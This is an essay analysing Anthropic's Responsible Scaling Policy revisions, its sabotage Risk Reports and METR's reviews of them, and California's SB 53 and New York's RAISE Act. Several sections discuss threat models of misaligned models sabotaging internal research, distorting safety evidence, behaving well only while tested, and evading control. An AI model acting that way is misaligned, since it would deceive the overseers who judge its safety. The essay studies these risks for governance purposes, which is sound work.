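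The safeguards that Anthropic fixed in advance were useful mainly because other people could read them. Critics noticed the insider amendment because they could compare the old and new definitions of the attackers in scope. Under a promise of "appropriate" safeguards like Amazon's, a company could make the same exception for its own staff without rewording its policy.

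## Anthropic's 2026 policy: required arguments in place of future safety levels

The Anthropic policy that governed Claude Opus 4 already had one threshold whose main new requirement was a written argument. A model would cross this threshold, called AI R&D-4 (research and development), if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and explaining how it had reduced them. The ASL-3 security standard also applied, but this added no new requirement for a model that already had ASL-3 protection because of its skill in biology.

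Secure servers do little against the threats at AI R&D-4. When Anthropic amended the policy in May 2025, it explained that these threats generally don't depend on stolen weights. They come from a model sabotaging work inside the company, for instance by distorting the evidence that staff use to judge whether its successors are safe. A safety argument about these threats has to cover both what the model can do and what it is inclined to do.

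### Writing the argument early

Anthropic practised on models it believed were still below the threshold. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on the models the company had deployed by that summer. They judged the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Another Anthropic team and METR each reviewed the report. METR received the unredacted text, sample data from earlier alignment assessments, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the ASL-4 autonomy threshold.

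By 10 February 2026, Anthropic had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it now published the report on Opus 4.6.

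Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes the threat and then supports its conclusion with numbered claims. The first concerns what to expect before testing, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The second is that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The third is that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

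The good test results are weak evidence without the claim that the model could not undermine them, because a model that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. That claim depends on the model's weaknesses, so it will become harder to support as models improve. A more reliable successor could produce the same test results and leave the company with a much weaker argument.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In some new tests where the models operated a computer, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more open to misuse, and sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. A written argument can take into account what a model is willing to do, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

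METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. Both reviews came after Anthropic had released the model, so METR's comments could improve the argument but not delay the launch.

Publishing the report made it less important to know whether Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, because crossing it would have required Anthropic to write much the same document. As with ASL-3 and Opus 4 in 2025, a mistake about the threshold became less dangerous, and Anthropic's response, in this case a written argument, became more important.

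### Why Anthropic stopped defining levels

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic described ASL-3 as a success but reported problems with the levels above it. It said that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, that the requirement had pushed the company to build better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

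One problem was that risk was hard to measure. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company called this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

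Anthropic could still protect its own models by applying the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. But it had also hoped that a crossing would persuade other companies and governments to act, and saying that it couldn't rule one out turned out to be a weak argument for action.

The other problem was that Anthropic might have been unable to meet the higher levels. It pointed to SL5, the RAND Corporation's highest grade of protection for model weights, which RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

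Together, these problems create an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a doubtful case as a crossing, which was practical for Opus 4 because Anthropic could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. One level higher, the same rule would have required safeguards that Anthropic perhaps could not build, and without them it would have had to fall back on a weaker model or pause training. The people deciding whether they could rule out a crossing also ran the company, and the tests were unclear enough that they could decide in its favour without being dishonest. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that this happened. Still, the pressure not to apply the rule was likely to be greatest when the rule mattered most.

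A policy that requires an argument weakens this incentive, because admitting that a model has crossed a threshold no longer stops the launch automatically. The lack of an automatic stop is also the policy's main weakness.

Unlike the others, Anthropic's remaining reason depends on its competitors, and it has little to do with how a policy specifies safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described a collective action problem. The old policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. If it paused while others kept developing AI without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

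This is not an argument against fixed safeguards for each capability level. A company could keep an exact list and promise to follow it as long as its rivals did the same, or a government could impose the list on everyone. A promise to stop whenever the safety argument is inadequate would set a company back just as much in a race. Anthropic seems to see some value in graded rules for governments, since one of the goals it published with version 3.0 was to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases.

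### Strong arguments, with ASL-3 as the minimum

The new policy centers on a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version below is from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through normal access or stolen weights |
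| Models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Models have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Report on the models' abilities and inclinations, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models won't commit such sabotage |
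| Models automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of AI development, assess alignment, improve red-teaming and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The recommendations specify in advance which people or systems the argument must cover and what it must show, but not which tests to run or what counts as "strong". Anthropic lists measures that an argument will "likely require", such as restrictions on the model's behaviour that jailbreakers cannot easily get past. In an appendix, it says it found fixed lists of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid". It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to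 decide which developers must provide arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

The policy keeps ASL-3 as a minimum. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used under ASL-3, along with access controls, payments for reported jailbreaks and "a number of noteworthy security controls". It may change the details if the protection stays equally strong. A comparison with an existing system is easier to test than a general promise of "robust" classifiers, because testers can run the same attacks against the old and new versions, though outsiders would need access to both.

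The difference between the columns matters a great deal for the higher thresholds. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations on known weapons and misaligned models. It makes no such forecast for new kinds of weapons or automated research, where its plan falls well short of what it thinks would make the industry safe. With certain exceptions that depend on its competitors, Anthropic must publish its reasoning about the risk but doesn't have to produce a strong argument before continuing.

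Anthropic's own plan for insiders is also narrower than the policy's recommendations. Version 2.2 did not require the ASL-3 security standard to protect against most employees with access to the weights. The new recommendations on automated research cover employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this change and read it as a requirement to protect against insiders. Anthropic itself will keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by staff or models.

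### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones did. When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

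For each threat, Anthropic describes its evidence about the models and their safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk. It must say whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold and whether it meets its own recommendation for the industry. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk, and report any important safeguards that it changed or failed to maintain since the last report. The company promises either to keep its practices in line with what it has described or to "track and report" the differences, so it can change a safeguard without breaking the policy as long as it reports the change later.

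In-house experts write the draft, and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public version hides something important.

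The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are worse. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the marginal risk argument played a "major role" in a decision.

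### What the thresholds still decide

Anthropic no longer defines future sets of safeguards, but it still needs thresholds. The threshold for automated research is especially important because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which triggers two further duties.

Anthropic must commission a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see the report with almost no redactions. They have 30 days to publish comments on the reasoning, the conclusions and whether the redactions were fair. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

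The other duty is to delay development in certain situations that depend on competitors. Putting this threshold in the wrong place can therefore mean that nobody has to check the argument.

Anthropic has redefined the threshold repeatedly.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Models can fully automate entry-level AI research; a separate, higher threshold covers dramatic acceleration |
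| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, now clearly about overall AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

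In version 3.4, progress has "doubled" when developers make two normal years' gains in a single year. Suppose that in a normal year they use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Progress would then have doubled if they achieved an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

The comparison is the harder part. Anthropic has to compare its rate of progress with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It also has to compare it with the rate it would now expect without that help, but nobody can observe that rate.

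The July revision also settled a case that people had disagreed about under the old wording. If progress would have slowed but AI assistance keeps it steady, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed. This makes sense for a threshold meant to warn that AI progress is about to accelerate itself, but it means AI could do a great deal of the company's research without crossing it.

In May 2026, with version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapons. The February threshold applied to models that could significantly help capable teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new one applies to models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to make a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A less destructive weapon now counts, but the model has to contribute more, so it is hard to tell whether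 the threshold is higher or lower overall.

Because of these changes, a finding of "not crossed" in February 2026 means something different from the same finding in August. A policy with fixed safeguards for each level would have had the same problem, since Anthropic also changed its thresholds under the old system. Readers can still compare the published versions. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still current.

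### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic opened version 2.2 by describing its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. In version 3.0, it promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic is close to having a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it does at least as well.

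That leaves out the case where Anthropic's rivals are close behind and careless, which is when the public would most want someone to stop.

The old promise also had an exception for dangerous rivals, but Anthropic needed a finding about a competitor before it could relax its safeguards. Under the new policy, it needs strong evidence about its competitors before it has any duty to stop, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. Poor evidence about rivals, which used to keep the safeguards in place, now leaves Anthropic with no duty to stop. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, which clarifies its intentions but creates no obligation.

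In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Under version 3.4, when neither of the two situations applies, holding a model back depends on Anthropic's willingness to do so.

Another objection is that Anthropic judges its own progress. The policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build a red-teaming method that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the outside researchers in its payment scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, after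 comparing an automated system with the scheme's results from April to September. Anthropic had described the comparison in advance, which makes the claim more credible than a bare announcement, but it still chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result itself.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, consider the roadmap and the Risk Reports valuable for transparency, though they agree that both rely largely on self-reporting. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. On balance, they would still rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow.

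They are right that an empty promise is worse than none, because other people may rely on it. But this defence assumes that Anthropic would have broken its promise, and whether it did was partly up to Anthropic. The company had already dropped its commitment to define ASL-4 in advance, shortly before it released a model under ASL-3. It then dropped its broader commitment to stop, before it had reached the levels where it seemed most likely to have to. Anyone deciding how far to trust the new promises has good reason to ask whether Anthropic will keep them when that becomes difficult.

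### How the first Risk Reports held up

Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) with version 3.0 of the policy. No model had yet crossed the threshold above which external review is required, but METR reviewed the section on automated research.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research, but did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. The models did so well on most autonomy tests that the tests no longer distinguished between them, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

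With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6, including from METR's own tests. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed that the report's argument had failed.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was more candid and more worrying. It makes eight main claims about misaligned models alone, lists ways the company could be wrong, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic still judged that it had not met the research threshold, though with less confidence, and raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

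The company also disclosed that for 11 months it had run no bioweapon classifiers on its contractors' conversations with its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported for The Next Web that about 133 million exchanges went unscreened. Anthropic downgraded its verdict from February. The gap must have opened by September 2025, when the old policy was still in force, so neither the old policy nor the new one prevented it. A safety argument is unsound if it relies on a safeguard that isn't running, however good the reasoning. Outside reviewers who see only the written report would struggle to catch this kind of error.

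The duty to review past practice gave Anthropic a reason to report the gap. Mowshowitz had doubted that the Risk Reports would be worth much. In writing about the August report, he admitted that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things when it did not have to. He also pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gained the power in April to demand an external review, did not use it for this report.

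METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report, on terms that varied a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither. METR expected different terms in future, after Anthropic announced a new arrangement that gives independent evaluators wider access.

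METR had much wider access for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the research threshold by then. It calculated that the figures in the private report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline. In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain, that rate would bring about a 76-fold gain, compared with a threshold of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The evidence could support either answer, because the gap is so small and nobody can observe the baseline.

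Outsiders could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but the public could not see the reasons behind them.

AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy uses a different baseline, one without much help from AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 6 November 2026).

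### The judgements of autumn 2026

In its system card of September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known kinds of biological weapons. This changed little, because the ASL-3 protections were already Anthropic's minimum. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.2, it failed to extend its protections to the most likely routes to a new weapon. But even a finding that the model had crossed the threshold would not have committed Anthropic to the near-SL4 security it recommends for the industry.

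*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale to trace how the company changed its position on the automated research threshold. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

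The statements are compatible because version 3.4 counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has seen. A forecast is harder for anyone else to check than a measurement, but it can give earlier warning, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time that progress appears in test results. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment.

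Anthropic declared the threshold met in a share prospectus. This is weak evidence that a company is more willing to admit crossing a threshold when the admission doesn't oblige it to stop, because investors can sue over a serious omission from a prospectus, and Anthropic may have disclosed the crossing for that reason. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

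It is also unclear whether the declaration made external review mandatory under the general rule. That rule applies when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expected pace of progress, and maintained that its newest released model had not crossed it. On a literal reading, the company could have met the threshold without having a highly capable model. In its separate plan for automated research, Anthropic does promise externally reviewed reports, so a review should follow either way. The company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

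## California and New York: one trigger and a protocol the developer writes

Anthropic wrote its policy voluntarily, and no American law required frontier AI developers to have one until 2026. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, covers a similar law in Illinois.

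The California and New York laws both have stricter predecessors. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Both earlier texts would have allowed a court to find a model too dangerous to release, which the final laws do not.

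| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | The same, or a copy distilled from such a model for over $5 million; the developer must also have spent over $100 million on such training | Training with over 10^26 operations; the main duties also require yearly revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53 |
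| Document | Safety and security protocol, before training | Safety and security protocol, before deployment | Frontier AI framework on ten topics | The same ten topics, "in detail" |
| Named safeguards | A way to shut the model down; the rest must be "appropriate" | None; they must be "appropriate" | None | None |
| Can the law forbid release? | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, on the same ground | No | Only if the developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement and paid its fees |
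| Who can find the document inadequate? | A court, if the Attorney General sues; auditors check compliance | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, but only for missing content or misleading statements | As in SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

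All four texts concern very large harms. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

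### Reasonable care, unreasonable risk and following a plan

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Under that standard, a court asks what a careful developer would have done, and a developer that did as much has met its duty even if the model later causes harm. Mowshowitz pointed out in his *Guide to SB 1047* that this is the ordinary common law standard, and that nobody would have had to prove a model safe.

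According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban depends on the risk the model poses, so being careful isn't always enough to comply. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the first section, has built the best filters anyone knows how to build, but Heron still gives novices serious help with a pathogen. The developer has taken reasonable care but may still have to keep Heron off the market.

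SB 53 imposes neither duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so a court compares what the developer did with what it wrote. If Heron's framework requires the developer only to consider further safeguards when tests go badly, the developer can consider and reject them, publish a summary, release the model, and probably still comply with SB 53.

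The New York bill as passed, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was closer to SB 1047. It required a developer to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk and prohibited it from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Deployment included most of the developer's own use of the model, apart from research and testing.

Even the stricter bills would have let a developer release a model without outside approval, and the Attorney General would then have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. But the prospect of a lawsuit would have given the developer a reason to prepare a sound argument, and the state would have had material to challenge it. The text passed in New York required records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the developer's tests, and it let the Attorney General see the protocol, on request, with almost nothing blacked out.

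SB 1047 came closest to requiring a risk argument. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, developers would have had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement within 30 days of using or releasing a model, and every year after that. The statement would have had to assess the harm the model might do and whether the protocol was sufficient. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists annual audits and a new regulatory board.

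### What the documents must cover

Under the definition in New York's passed text, a safety and security protocol had to describe reasonable protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could therefore have argued that a weak document did not count as a protocol at all. SB 53 defines a framework as any set of documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", without setting a standard for how well they must do so.

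The SB 53 framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and testing for capability thresholds
- applying safeguards when test results call for them
- reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate before release or extensive internal use
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
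- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get around oversight

These are the subjects that Anthropic's policies cover, and SB 53 explicitly allows several tiers of thresholds. A developer can submit a complete set of capability levels with safeguards for each, or something much less substantial, because "describes how [it] approaches" is a weak requirement. A company that never uses outside evaluators could arguably satisfy the clause on third parties by disclosing that it doesn't.

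New York's amended act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics, according to the Assembly's text of the amendment on the New York State Senate website. This wording should make it a little harder for a developer to comply with only general statements.

An earlier print of the New York bill, Senate print 6953-A, guarded better against vague protocols. It required the protocol to state its requirements specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, and it required an independent auditor to check compliance every year. Lawmakers dropped both provisions before passing the bill, which at that point still banned unreasonable risk. The amended act has no such ban, and the developer's central duty is now to follow its own protocol, so a requirement that the protocol be checkable would matter more than it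 did then.

Hochul objected that the passed bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill's requirement to have "appropriate safeguards" was vague, and lawmakers could have fixed that by naming some safeguards. Instead, they removed that requirement and adopted California's list of topics, which is more specific about what a developer must write but requires it to achieve less.

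### Does SB 53 depend on an argument at all?

A developer can comply with SB 53 without arguing that its model is acceptably safe. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but it does not have to conclude that the remaining risk is low. It could report a serious risk, release the model in a way its framework allows and owe no penalty.

Two clauses might still bring a court close to judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Under the first, the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that covered cybersecurity in one empty sentence might not comply. But the court would be checking whether the developer had addressed each topic, so a framework that described a poor safeguard at length would pass.

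The clause on false statements goes further. Developers may not materially mislead people about how much catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or what they are doing to manage it. Statements made in good faith are exempt only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". If a company wrongly announced that the risk from Heron was very low, honest belief would not be a sufficient defence. The court would have to ask whether the company's reasoning was reasonable, which is close to judging a risk argument.

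But a developer can avoid this test by claiming less. Its lawyers may well advise it to publish test scores and leave out the conclusion. The clause also doesn't cover a bad argument for a true conclusion. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, but METR agreed with the claim, so it would be hard to call it false.

Under SB 53, the public still relies on the developer's reasoning about which safeguards it needs, perhaps as heavily as under a law that required a written safety case. If that reasoning is wrong, it doesn't help that the developer follows its own framework faithfully. SB 53 gives nobody the job of checking the reasoning, so the first public allegation of a breach, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, concerns whether the company followed its own rule.

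### The case for disclosure

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. If policymakers act early, they may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

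I think that's a reasonable plan for a first law, though the verifying half is thin.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but unlike SB 1047 and the bill New York's legislature passed, it has no clause letting the Attorney General see them on request. The Attorney General would have to use other powers, such as demanding documents in a lawsuit.

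Disclosure makes voluntary promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy faced mainly embarrassment. Now, if its framework includes a capability threshold and a matching safeguard, it can be penalized for ignoring them. This also gives developers a reason to leave out strict thresholds and safeguards, as one would expect from Coglianese and Lazer's example of the firm that would rather not plan.

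Developers can also change the commitments in their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under SB 53, a company that did the same could wait until about three weeks after the launch to publish the change.

Employees may notice risks that the published documents leave out. SB 53 protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company has fully followed its framework. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing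 evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to find a disabled classifier might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may help. If a safety researcher reports a dangerous model whose developer has broken no rule, the Attorney General can pass the warning to the legislature or the federal government but cannot use SB 53 to stop the release. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

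The maximum fine of $1 million is small, at 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue above which a developer counts as "large". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but they cannot be fined because the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

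### Models below the compute line

These duties apply only to models that meet the trigger. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since backed that objection with figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high.

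The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a social media clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). SB 53's total also includes these stages, covering the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the result is not a frontier model. If the developer then improves that model with another 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered. But if it instead trains the base model in a different way with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the total is only 9.5 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, the count follows each model's ancestry, so a company can build several capable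 models from one base without any of them exceeding the threshold.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 doesn't settle whether the compute spent on the larger model counts towards the smaller one. The bill New York's legislature first passed explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but lawmakers dropped that clause when they amended the act to align it with California's law.

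Kaplan's figure doesn't take Anthropic itself out of SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or has begun training, even one model above the line, and "most" implies that some Claude models are. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million. But the main duties attach to particular models:

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it reach a large developer's models below 10^26? |
|---|---|
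| Framework | Not required to cover them |
| Report at release | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| Incident reports | Encouraged, not required |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | No, unless the statement concerns compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, because those clauses refer to any foundation model |

Kaplan did not settle which models are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and the Mythos and Fable models were above it. If that is right, SB 53 did not require a framework for Claude Opus 4.6, whose potential for sabotage Anthropic and METR examined at length. Anthropic covered it anyway under its own policy. A developer that had never crossed the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable its models were.

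The 10^26 limit is no longer clearly well below the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so relying on it now involves some assumption that models below it are safe. The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then achieve the same with a third of the compute. A developer using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, and SB 53 applies only above that number. These are an outsider's guesses, but any threefold gain in efficiency would bring the compute for a model that started at three times the limit down to the limit.

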